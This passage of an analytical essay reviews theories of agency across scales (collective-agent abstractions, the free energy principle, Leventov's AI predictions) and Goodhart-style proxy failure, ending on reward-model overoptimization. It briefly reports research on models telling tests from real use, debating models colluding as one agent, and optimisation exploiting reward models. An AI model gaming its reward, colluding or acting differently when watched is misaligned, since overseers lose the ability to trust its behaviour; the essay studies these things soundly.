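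The condition about detail is necessary because a crude summary can make a fixed policy look flexible. For example, a bank's clerks might approve every loan below £1,000 and refuse the rest, while the simple model records only whether a loan is below £2,000. If the share of applications below £2,000 that are also below £1,000 falls from half to a quarter, the bank's approval rate for that group falls from half to a quarter too. The bank seems to have become stricter, even though its clerks are following the same policy.

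The theorem is narrow. It doesn't apply to people, who change how they act when circumstances change, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first step towards a fuller theory. They suggest that such results could one day give some assurance that a set of AI systems hasn't formed a collective agent. I would be cautious about using this theorem that way, because a team of language models whose training has finished might satisfy the first condition, if we count everything the models read as input to a fixed policy. The team then wouldn't be a non-trivial agent under this definition, even though its members could read each other's messages, divide up a task and work around an obstacle.

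### An actor and a critic

The paper's clearest example of a collective agent is a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. One part of the program, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims to get a high prediction, so neither aims at reward, but together they seem to pursue it.

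In the simplest version there are two actions and two possible states of the world. Suppose the first action leads to the good state 20% of the time and the second action 70% of the time. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

so the actor chooses the second action. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first. A single agent that cared only about reward would do the same in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any choice of these probabilities, so the single-agent model is an exact abstraction.

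Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that we could treat the actor and the critic as one agent, but they hadn't shown why. The choice of model matters for safety because a standard test, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world, while the single-agent model shows that the pair does.

The proof covers interventions on the world and on the actor, but not on the critic, which the simple model leaves out. If an engineer made the critic overrate the worse action, the actor would choose that action and the pair would stop maximizing reward. So the pair counts as a single agent for predicting how it will respond to a new environment, but not for predicting what happens when a part breaks.

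### Five countries voting on pollution

The evidence for states comes from a simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from their own country's industrial pollution but suffers from the world total, and each country votes on its pollution level. The researchers changed how much citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and recorded the levels at which all five countries settled.

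The simple model has five agents instead of 1,000. Country $c$ chooses its pollution $q_c$ to maximise

$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

where $Q$ is the world total. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes that benefit level off, and the third is the harm from everyone's pollution. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{2} - \delta_c Q, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{A_c}{B_c}, \quad \delta_c = \frac{D_c}{B_c}$$

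The number $\alpha_c$ represents how much the country wants to pollute, and $\delta_c$ represents how much it cuts back when the world total rises. For two of the three voting systems, the researchers estimated $\delta_c$ from cases where only foreigners' preferences had changed. They trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into a value of $\alpha_c$ for each country, using 1,000 interventions for training and 500 new ones for testing.

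They repeated this with three voting systems. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. The country chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, it adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants. The baseline forecast was that the interventions would change nothing.

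| Voting system | Error, baseline | Error, countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The last row shows that the label "agent" can fail to fit a country. The citizens are the same in all three rows, and only the way of voting differs. The random dictator fits less well than the other two because the model assigns a country one set of preferences for each pattern of taxes, and a country that draws a new ruler each time has no stable set. If "agent" simply meant "whatever a country does", the random dictator would have fitted as well as the others. On this evidence, whether a state is an agent depends on how it makes its decisions.

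### How much of this is due to agency?

The failure in the last row is less specific to agency than it looks. The baseline's error under the random dictator is nearly four times its error under the other systems, even though the baseline is already the average result over many draws. Most of that error comes from which citizens happen to be drawn, which no single forecast could anticipate, whether or not it attributes goals to the country. If we knew who had been drawn, we could predict each country perfectly by assigning it the dictator's utility function.

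The two successes have a more serious problem, because the baseline is a constant. It is easy to beat for any model that notices the taxes. We can rearrange the formula for a country's pollution to get

$$\alpha_c = 2\,(q_c + \delta_c Q)$$

Suppose $\delta_c$ is 0.1 and the world total is 10. A country that pollutes 3 units then has an $\alpha_c$ of 8, and one that pollutes 1 unit has an $\alpha_c$ of 4. Some set of values fits exactly whatever the five countries do, and the network can set those values separately for each pattern of taxes. A tax on one country's citizens can even change another country's "preferences".

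A fair comparison would be with a network of the same size, trained on the same data to predict the five pollution levels directly, without utilities or agents. The paper has no such comparison in its main results or in its appendix on the experiments. If that network also reduced the error by about 90%, the assumption of agency would have added nothing to these forecasts. The assumption might still help in a stricter model, for example one in which $\alpha_c$ depends only on taxes on the country's own citizens. All foreign influence would then have to go through the world total, and the model could forecast the effects of new combinations of taxes that a less constrained network might get wrong.

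The design also favours the agent model, because countries have the same form of utility function as their citizens. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the country maximises a sum, and

$$\sum_i \left(a_i q_c - b_i q_c^2 - d_i Q^2\right) = \Big(\sum_i a_i\Big) q_c - \Big(\sum_i b_i\Big) q_c^2 - \Big(\sum_i d_i\Big) Q^2$$

The right-hand side is exactly the utility function that the model assumes, so the country is an agent by algebra alone, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out. The remaining error comes from imperfect training. Median voting is a better test, but the country still does what its median voter wants, and that voter has a utility function of the assumed form. The approximation is needed only because different citizens may be the median voter after different taxes.

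The simulation also doesn't address Moen's objection. The payments reward honesty in the first system. A citizen can't pull the median closer by exaggerating, and a dictator has no reason to lie. Members of real legislatures have many opportunities to vote strategically.

Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept, and nobody has yet used their method on a real state or company. A first attempt might use a retail chain whose head office could change the bonuses in some branches. Researchers could fit two models of the chain's prices, one with a single company-wide goal and one without goals, and compare their forecasts for a change not covered by the data, such as a new sales tax. Groups of AI agents should be easier to test, because researchers can rerun them with different instructions. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest studying safety schemes in which two models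 argue opposite sides before a judge, since these schemes could fail if the two models began to act as one agent.

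## Have theories of agency at every scale predicted anything about AI?

Jørgensen and colleagues took one kind of group at a time and asked whether a single goal could stand in for its members' goals. Other researchers want what they call a scale-free account of agency, in which the same equations describe a cell, a person, a company and a state. The most developed one is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the 2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended to almost anything that persists. Such a theory might let us predict how an AI system will behave before we have observed it.

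### The free energy principle

The principle borrows the Markov blanket from statistics. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, makes everything else uninformative about it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts an example from a textbook, in which a burglar alarm responds to movement and to power surges, and either a burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause the movement. Once we know that something moved, learning that it was the cat doesn't change our estimate of whether the alarm rang. The blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surges. The surges belong to it because, if the alarm rang, learning that there was a surge gives us less reason to think that anything moved.

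Friston draws the same kind of boundary around physical things. Sugar in the water affects a bacterium's interior through receptors on its surface, and the interior affects the water through the parts that make the bacterium swim. Those parts and the receptors form the blanket. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) describe blankets nested inside larger blankets, from single cells up to a human being. Other writers have applied the idea to societies and the climate.

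Let $e$ be the state of the outside world and $b$ the state of the blanket. Let $p$ be a model of how the two go together, and let $q$ be the probabilities that the bacterium's internal state represents. The variational free energy is

$$F = \sum_e q(e)\ln\frac{q(e)}{p(e,b)} = -\ln p(b) + D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(e)\,\|\,p(e\mid b)\big]$$

The term $-\ln p(b)$, called surprise, is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. The last term measures how far $q$ is from the best estimate of the outside world and is zero when they match.

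Suppose sugar is present half the time, and a receptor fires 90% of the time when there is sugar and 20% of the time when there isn't. If the receptor fires and the bacterium's internal state still represents even odds of sugar, $F$ is 0.86. If it represents an 82% chance of sugar, which is what Bayes' theorem gives, $F$ falls to 0.60, the lowest value any estimate can give. The bacterium can also reduce $F$ by swimming to a place where its receptors will be in a more probable state. Friston calls this combination of estimating and acting "active inference".

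The general argument starts with any system that keeps returning to the same range of states. When such a system enters an improbable state, it tends to move back towards more probable ones, so on average it reduces its surprise. If it also has a Markov blanket, we can match its internal states to probabilities about the outside world. Under some further assumptions, the internal states then change, on average, as they would if the system were reducing $F$.

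A rock keeps its shape for centuries, and its surface separates its interior from the weather, so it seems to qualify under the free energy principle as well. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call the principle "(almost) tautological". They start from the fact that a thing exists and ask what it must do, rather than asking, as biologists usually do, what it must do in order to exist.

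### Everything or almost nothing

Some critics complain that the free energy principle fits everything, and others that it fits hardly anything. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), it only reinterprets the behaviour of systems already described. To predict anything, a researcher has to choose a particular model $p$, and the principle doesn't determine which. Friston and colleagues compare it to the principle of least action, from which physicists can derive the path of a ball. But not every conceivable system obeys a least-action law, so physicists learned something when they found that balls and planets do.

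Litwin and Miłkowski (2020), in *Unification by Fiat*, make a similar charge against predictive processing, a related theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. They found writers using "precision", the theory's term for the reliability of a signal, to explain attention, confidence, trust and how strongly a mother's face stands out to a child, often by equating precision with the thing being explained. They argue that the parts of a unified theory must be connected, so that a single fact could count against different parts. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, later described predictive processing as a modelling tool with unlimited room for adjustment, rather than a unifying theory.

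Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating a statistical boundary as a physical one. In the alarm example, the blanket is part of a model that somebody drew, and a person who left out the power surges would have drawn a different blanket. They call this a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use "Friston blanket" for one that is supposed to be the real boundary of a living thing. The mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't show that Friston blankets exist. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on their paper, treats the blanket as dependent on the observer, much as Abel and colleagues treat agency.

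Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, took the assumptions literally and checked them in very simple systems with weak linear links between the parts and some random noise. Removing the direct links between inside and outside didn't guarantee a Markov blanket, because the two could still become correlated through the loop of sensing and acting. Another assumption generally required the parts to influence each other symmetrically, but organisms and their surroundings affect each other in quite different ways.

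Aguilera and colleagues also found that the average movement described by the principle poorly predicted what a system would do next. To a first approximation, the two matched only if there was no noise and the system sensed its surroundings without affecting them.

These complaints are compatible. If we read the assumptions loosely, a rock, a bacterium and a bank all qualify, so qualifying tells us very little about a system. The principle makes a substantial claim about a system's statistics only if we read them strictly, and then someone would have to check that a bank or a language model satisfies it.

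### Testing the models instead

Friston and colleagues accept that nobody can falsify the principle as a piece of mathematics, but say it is useful for building particular models. Once a researcher commits to a specific $p$ for a specific animal, the resulting model makes predictions that can be wrong. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) adds that experimenters mostly weigh the evidence for different models rather than refute a single one.

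*The math is not the territory* (2021) argues that both admirers and critics have largely misjudged the free energy principle, and it distinguishes a model's mathematical structure from what its users take it to represent. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) also rejects the charge that the principle confuses a model with the world.

This is a reasonable defence, but it means that a successful prediction supports the particular model rather than the principle. If a free-energy model correctly predicts where a bacterium will swim, that supports the $p$ somebody chose for bacteria, but it doesn't help us choose a $p$ for a bank. By Myrvold's measure, the principle would unify bacteria and banks only if a finding about one changed our expectations about the other, for example because the same learning rate had to hold in both.

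Byrnes makes a similar point in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* with an example from physics. Hamiltonian mechanics applies to stars, but it would be nonsense to say they burn hydrogen because of it, since it applies equally to things that don't burn hydrogen. Likewise, an agent may or may not learn a model of its surroundings, and we can't work out which from a principle that covers every living thing. Even *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, which rejects Byrnes's criticisms, calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, though still useful in the way Newtonian mechanics is.

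### What the alignment versions offer

Richard Ngo's scale-free theory of agency is still a research programme. Ngo thinks of an intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents that have found a way to decide together. He hopes to develop the mathematics from active inference and from approaches to bargaining that multiply the parties' gains instead of adding them.

One of Ngo's test cases is a choice between $5 and $10. One part of the agent works out the consequences of taking the $5, and another does the same for the $10. Whether the agent chooses well depends on how these parts reason about each other, and Ngo hopes a theory could specify the relationship they need. So far he has proposed research directions but no theorem or forecast.

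In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit sets three requirements for a theory of agents made of agents. The theory must treat a company and its employees as the same type of mathematical object, use objects that represent goals and beliefs, and describe real situations, such as a company gaining power at its employees' expense. Kulveit likes active inference because it represents nearly everything as a belief, but says a good formalism is still missing.

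A reviewer of Kulveit's essay suggested a toy formalism under which a group can at least fail to count as an agent. An agent counts as having intended a choice if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make that choice strictly better than every alternative. This rules out constant utility functions, which make every option equally good.

Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both flip. Each player might have intended to flip, for example if each wanted to match the other but expected the other to choose the opposite of any fixed choice. But the pair can't have intended both flips, because they give the pair the average value of the four possible results, and choosing the best of the four directly would be at least as good. The conclusion is clear in this example, but the example is much simpler than a company.

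Roman Leventov's essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* quotes the biologist Michael Levin as saying that experiments should determine how much agency to attribute to a system, according to which model best helps us predict and control it. Levin arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. We have to rebuild a clock, but we can reset a thermostat, reward a dog and reason with a person.

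This is close to Dennett's test but adds control. A developer could apply it by checking which method stops an unwanted behaviour with the least effort: new instructions, retraining or direct changes to a network's numbers. The developer could use the criterion to interpret the result, but not to predict it.

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, does prove a theorem, the Law of the Stack. Bennett describes systems as layers, such as cells, organs and organisms, or a chip and the software that runs on it. Each layer follows a policy that restricts its behaviour. Let $w$ be the number of ways of adding further commitments, including none, that the lower layer's policy leaves open. These become the vocabulary of the layer above, whose statements are combinations of vocabulary items. Since $w$ items have at most $2^w$ combinations,

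$$U + n \le 2^w$$

Here $n$ is the number of correct outputs at the upper layer. $U$, Bennett's measure of adaptability, is the largest number of options beyond those $n$ that a correct policy at that layer leaves open. The upper layer has at most 8 statements if the lower layer leaves 3 items, and at most 1,024 if it leaves 10.

Bennett concludes that living things adapt more efficiently than current AI because their cells and organs keep adapting, whereas engineers fix the design of a chip. Bennett's proof is correct but doesn't establish this. The theorem counts the options that a lower layer leaves open, and a chip whose design never changes can still run an enormous number of programs. The limit may also rarely matter because it rises so fast, reaching about $10^{30}$ with 100 items.

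Bennett also uses the theorem to derive a minimum for free energy at the upper layer:

$$F \ge \log_2 N - w$$

where $N$ is the number of viable futures that the upper layer can express. This appears to predict that a rigid lower layer will keep free energy high. But the upper layer can express at most $2^w$ statements of any kind, so $\log_2 N$ can never exceed $w$, and the minimum can never rise above zero. Free energy can't be negative under Bennett's definition anyway, so the inequality rules nothing out. We would learn more from the experiments Bennett suggests for the future, in which researchers would vary which layers of a machine can adapt and measure what happens.

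### Scoring Leventov's predictions

Leventov wrote his essay in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and drew conclusions about AI from several of these theories. He accepts that nearly anything counts as an agent under the free energy principle, including a series of Nvidia chips, and that if a system is an agent, its environment is one too. Despite this broad definition of an agent, seven of his claims are specific enough to check.

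| Claim | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Training on text alone will lead chatbots to predict conversations as themselves, not just imitate conversations they have read | Agents act to confirm their model of themselves |
| If chatbots ask about unclear requests without having learned to from examples, that will strongly support active inference | Agents look for information that reduces uncertainty |
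| Models will develop an internal signal for unusual prompts and answer them more randomly | Varied answers help a model adapt faster |
| Chatbots probably won't be able to tell training from real use | Their training text includes conversations between older versions and users |
| Models in use don't plan, except over a series of chat replies | They have no experience of time |
| AI services will form ecosystems that include critics and classifiers | Systems favour surroundings similar to themselves |
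| AI tutors will make people more alike | A single service will teach a huge number of people |

The claim about identity has done poorly. Around the start of 2025, users found that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that it was imitating conversations in its training data. Developers usually have to train a model to keep a consistent identity. Some evidence supports Leventov's related idea that an AI's goals will appear in its description of itself. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-takers, although no training example had described them that way.

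Chatbots haven't shown much spontaneous curiosity either. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested models by revealing a task's instructions a little at a time. The models did 39% worse on average than when they received all the instructions at once, partly because they guessed the missing details and answered too early. Some research tools begin by asking the user questions, but their developers designed them to do so.

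Models have a signal for some kinds of unfamiliarity. Javier Ferrando and colleagues found patterns inside Google's Gemma models that indicate whether a model recognises a name. When they strengthened the pattern for unknown names, the chat model more often refused to answer, so the signal seems to produce caution rather than the varied answers Leventov expected.

Leventov's doubt that chatbots could tell training from real use now looks weaker. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether conversations came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. This suggests that artificial conversations contain recognisable clues, but it doesn't refute Leventov, because tests aren't the same as training.

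The claim about planning is the clearest failed prediction. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. They found that the model had represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line ending in that word. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line. Leventov allowed for planning across several replies in a chat, but this was planning within a single reply.

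Leventov was broadly right that companies would combine AI services, and many products now use some models to check the work of others. But he noted that this was already happening when he wrote, and the theory doesn't explain it well. According to the theory, systems favour similar neighbours, but a critic is useful because it does a different job from the model it criticises.

Leventov's claim that students would pick up an AI tutor's vocabulary has indirect support. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in people's speech after its release. One doesn't need a theory of agency to expect this when huge numbers of people use the same service.

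None of these claims strictly followed from the free energy principle. The two that did best had ordinary explanations, and Leventov sometimes left the theory a way out. For example, he said that spontaneous questions from a chatbot would strongly confirm it, but that the design of current models might prevent them from becoming curious. Let $h$ be the theory and $E$ the appearance of such questions. The rules of probability require

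$$\Pr(h) = \Pr(E)\Pr(h\mid E) + \Pr(\text{not }E)\Pr(h\mid \text{not }E)$$

If seeing the questions would make the theory more probable, then not seeing them must make it less probable, because the theory's probability before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after the two possible results. The more easily the theory's supporters can excuse a failure to ask, the less the questions would have counted in its favour.

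His discussion of self-improving AI is even more flexible. He suggests that such an AI might divide itself into modules because this would make it more predictable to itself. He also allows that it might become one gigantic network, and says that people who forecast either outcome should explain how it makes the AI more predictable to itself. This is close to Kitcher's example in which whatever happens is what God wanted.

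### How far ahead does an organisation plan?

A critic on the forum where Ngo posted his theory made a simpler guess, which is easier to test. The critic proposed that an agent's planning horizon, $H$, is proportional to the time $T$ in which competition could remove it:

$$H = kT$$

A company could make ten-year investments, for example, if no rival could bankrupt it within about ten years. The critic thought this would leave some things unexplained, such as how millions of people cooperate to build a country.

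Economists already have reason to expect safer firms to plan further ahead, so only the claim that a firm's planning horizon is proportional to its expected survival time is new. If a firm has a constant yearly risk $\lambda$ of failing and discounts future money at a rate $r$, a pound due in $t$ years is worth $e^{-(r+\lambda)t}$ today, and the firm's typical horizon is $1/(r+\lambda)$.

If $r$ is 5%, a firm with a 20% yearly risk has an expected life of 5 years and a horizon of 4 years. A firm with a 1% yearly risk has an expected life of 100 years but a horizon of only about 17. The safer firm's horizon is therefore about four times as long under ordinary discounting, but twenty times as long under the critic's rule.

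To tell these apart, researchers would need failure rates for many industries, which statistical offices already publish, and a measure of how far ahead firms plan. They could estimate planning from the lifespan of the equipment firms buy or how quickly managers require an investment to pay for itself. They would also need cases in which something outside the firm changed the threat of failure, because planning well may itself help firms survive longer.

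Some existing studies come close, though none estimated $k$. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied Argentine legislators whose term lengths were set by lottery, and found that those with longer terms put more effort into legislative work. They attributed this to the legislators having more time to benefit from their effort. Evidence about firms is mixed. Competition from Chinese imports seems to have increased patenting by European firms but reduced it among American ones, although patents are only a rough measure of planning.

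For AI, it isn't clear what counts as removal. If it means replacement by a newer model, the simplest version of the rule fits recent history poorly. The research group METR found that the length of software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, with no comparable increase in how long developers kept each model. But task length isn't quite the same as a planning horizon. A fairer test would train AI agents to run firms in simulated markets with different bankruptcy rates, then check whether their investments lengthen in proportion to their expected survival, with the same $k$ as for human firms.

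## Do proxies fail for the same reason in schools, brains and reward models?

Proxy failure is a narrower idea than agency at every scale, and the strongest candidate so far for a mechanism that institutions and AI systems share. Its best-known form is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975.

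### Rat tails, test scores and dopamine

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the city's rat population by paying for dead rats, and later for just the tails. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began to breed rats for the bounty. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) starts from this case and argues that the same mechanism operates in schools, brains and evolution.

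They divide each case into a regulator, a goal, a proxy and agents. The regulator can't easily observe the goal, so it rewards or selects agents according to the proxy. They call anything the regulator rewards or selects an "agent", even if it has no goals and takes no action.

| Case | Regulator | Agents | Goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | Colonial government | Residents | Fewer rats | Rat tails |
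| Schools | Government | Teachers and schools | Knowledge and skills | Test scores |
| Addiction | The brain's system for ranking behaviours | Neural representations of actions | Well-being | Dopamine signals |
| Marsupial birth | Mother | Newborns | Healthy offspring | Speed in reaching a teat |
| Language model training | Training procedure | Possible ways of answering | Good answers | Reward model's score |

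Their article leaves most of AI to other writers, but the scheme fits the last row easily.

John and colleagues expect a pressure towards proxy failure whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal equally well. The system will sooner or later find those ways, which are often easier than serving the goal. For example, one observer saw 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. A newborn can win a teat by being healthy, but it can also win one by diverting growth from the rest of its body to build strong forearms.

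Addiction is the paper's main new example. The brain uses dopamine as a rough estimate of how valuable an action is, and a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections that led to the action. Many addictive drugs cause the burst directly, so the brain strengthens drug-seeking even though the drug did the person no good. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, which makes everything else seem less worth doing. On this account, proxy failure doesn't require intent, because no part of the brain is trying to cheat.

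John and colleagues conclude that such cases are more than superficially alike because one mechanism produces them all. Their claim rules out very little as it stands, because they add that the pressure doesn't always make a proxy fail. A firm whose bonuses reward the wrong work may go bankrupt, for instance, so its managers have a reason to fix the bonuses. We can therefore attribute a proxy's failure to the pressure and its success to a constraint, such as the risk of bankruptcy. We would have to measure both beforehand to predict which will happen. They suggest that proxies fail more often in more complex systems, but acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing.

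### Objections about goals

The journal published 20 commentaries on the article, and John and colleagues took the many new examples in them as confirmation of their scheme. But these examples are weak evidence because the scheme is easy to apply.

Tuomas Pernu, in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (2024), argues that the account isn't general enough. If proxy failure can happen without intentions, words like "goal" and "agent" are misleading. Pernu would instead describe two adaptive controllers connected by a signal. When one tries to control the other, the other adjusts, and the signal no longer means what it did. Whether we call this a failure depends on our perspective, since in addiction the dopamine system is working as it should. John and colleagues reply that a controller's target state is a goal under another name. They seem to be right, but as with the slime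 mould, any prediction would have to come from an equation, whichever words we choose.

The biologist Peter Nonacs points out that some of the failures disappear if we change the goal. A peacock's enormous tail is a bad proxy if the peahen's goal is healthy sons, but a good one if her goal is grandchildren, because her sons will inherit the tail and attract mates. John and colleagues accept that a proxy fails only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. Abel and colleagues described a similar frame-dependence for agency, and the same danger arises here if people choose the goal after seeing the outcome.

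Fernández-Dols (2024) argues in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* that the goals themselves are to blame when proxies fail. No measure could translate justice, liberty or sanctity into a number, so it makes little sense to ask whether a proxy for them has succeeded. For example, Mafia members may sincerely observe Catholic rites, a proxy for sanctity, without becoming saints, yet the church has lasted for many centuries. On this view, an institution survives by maintaining an illusion that it is achieving its goal. John and colleagues agree that proxies often serve to justify existing power, but they think blaming the goals goes too far, since a poor measure of justice may still be worth improving.

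This objection affects any comparison between schools and AI. In laboratory studies of reward models, researchers often choose the goal and can measure it exactly. An education ministry that wants well-educated citizens has no exact measure of that goal, so it can only compare one test with another that it trusts more.

In their reply, John and colleagues also distinguish open failure, where the proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, from closed failure, where the proxy gets worse because people pursue it. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help in the first case but will usually do harm in the second.

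The psychologist Bruce Burns offers a reason why some proxies don't get worse with use. Doctors can decide how to treat a possible heart attack by asking at most three questions, about the patient's heart rate, age and blood pressure. The rule is sometimes wrong, but it doesn't get worse, because doctors and hospitals both want patients to survive. Burns concludes that a proxy is more likely to fail when a regulator uses it to impose a goal that the agents don't share. This may well be true of people, but it can't explain why proxies fail in reward models, because the possible answers in the last row of the table have no goals.

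### What selection does to a noisy measure

A proxy can mislead us even if nobody reacts to it. Let $G$ be the goal, $\xi$ the error and $M = G + \xi$ the proxy. Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance. If we select a case in which the proxy equals $p$, nothing distinguishes the goal from the error, so both have the same expected value. Since they add up to $p$,

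$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = p] = \frac{p}{2}$$

Under these assumptions, schools whose marks are ten points above the mean are, on average, only five points better than the mean. A ministry that wants good schools should still choose those with the highest marks.

The result is very different if the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, so that extreme errors are far more common than extreme values of the goal. Suppose the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, while the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. The table compares this error with a normal error that has the same variance as the goal.

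| We select cases with a proxy above | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, moderate selection helps, but very strong selection achieves almost nothing because nearly every huge proxy value comes from a huge error. A high overall correlation between the proxy and the goal gives little protection. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that safely selecting the top 1% can require a correlation of 0.99995.

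*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes three possible outcomes as selection on a proxy grows stronger. In the benign case, the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy disappears among the selected cases. In the weak case, the goal stays below some limit that is lower than its maximum. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum.

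Normally distributed errors are benign. When we select cases with a proxy above 10, the correlation between proxy and goal among them is only about 0.13, so the proxy has ceased to be a good measure. Yet these cases average more than five standard deviations above the mean on the goal. We therefore can't tell from the usual wording of Goodhart's law whether pursuing a measure does harm.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of their examples, large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, as might happen if the teachers who drill hardest for the exam teach the least. Selecting strongly for the proxy then picks out cases where the goal is lowest. The result is worse when the error has a lighter tail, meaning that large errors are rarer. If the chance of an error above 100 is one in ten thousand, selecting for a proxy above 100 reduces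 the expected goal to about a ten-thousandth of its ordinary value, and if the chance is one in a million, to about a millionth.

Whether harder selection helps therefore depends on the shape of the errors and their relation to the goal, and researchers can measure both. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. A ministry that gave every pupil two different tests could similarly study the gaps between their scores on the two. If the errors in both domains had light tails, the same formulas would apply, though the errors might still have different causes.

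### When the proxy leaves something out

Schools also have limited time, which the calculations above ignore. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several things that people value, only some of which count towards the proxy.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example with two goods, which we can take to be a school's results in tested subjects, $x$, and in untested subjects, $y$. True value is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$. Neither good can fall below zero, and resources allow only combinations with

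$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Suppose the school starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6. It has spare resources, so it can raise $x$ to about 3.6 without reducing $y$, which brings the total to about 6.6. After that, every gain in $x$ reduces $y$. At $x = 4$ and $y = 2$ the total is back to 6, and when $y$ reaches zero the total is only 4.25. True value rises and then falls, even though $x$ is measured without error.

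Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process continues to its end, everything the proxy leaves out sinks to its minimum. If anything left out were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it further and use the resources to raise the proxy. They also give a condition, called compactness, under which the loss can become as large as you like, provided the neglected goods can sink low enough.

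Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it holds when the school starts with 2 of each, yet pursuing the proxy then raises the total from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm in those cases too.

Neth's replacement, called actual balance, is easier to check. It holds if losing all of some neglected good we now have would leave us worse off than we are today, whatever we gained in exchange. Pursuing the proxy for long enough must then do harm. The condition is plausible for a school that would have to give up all its untested subjects. But the result concerns only the long run, so a ministry can't use it to predict whether the harm will begin next year or in fifty years.

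The limited resource is less clear for a language model. An answer about history doesn't use up time that the model needs for music. But some good qualities do exclude each other. For example, an answer can't both agree with a mistaken user and be correct. Before applying the theorem, a developer would have to find such conflicts and confirm that the reward leaves out the more important quality.

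### The curves for reward models

The best-known measurements date from 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised answers against those proxies, and then scored the answers with the gold model.

They measured optimization by how far the distribution of answers had moved from where it started. If $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, let $d = \sqrt{K}$. They fitted one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, and another for reinforcement learning:

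$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

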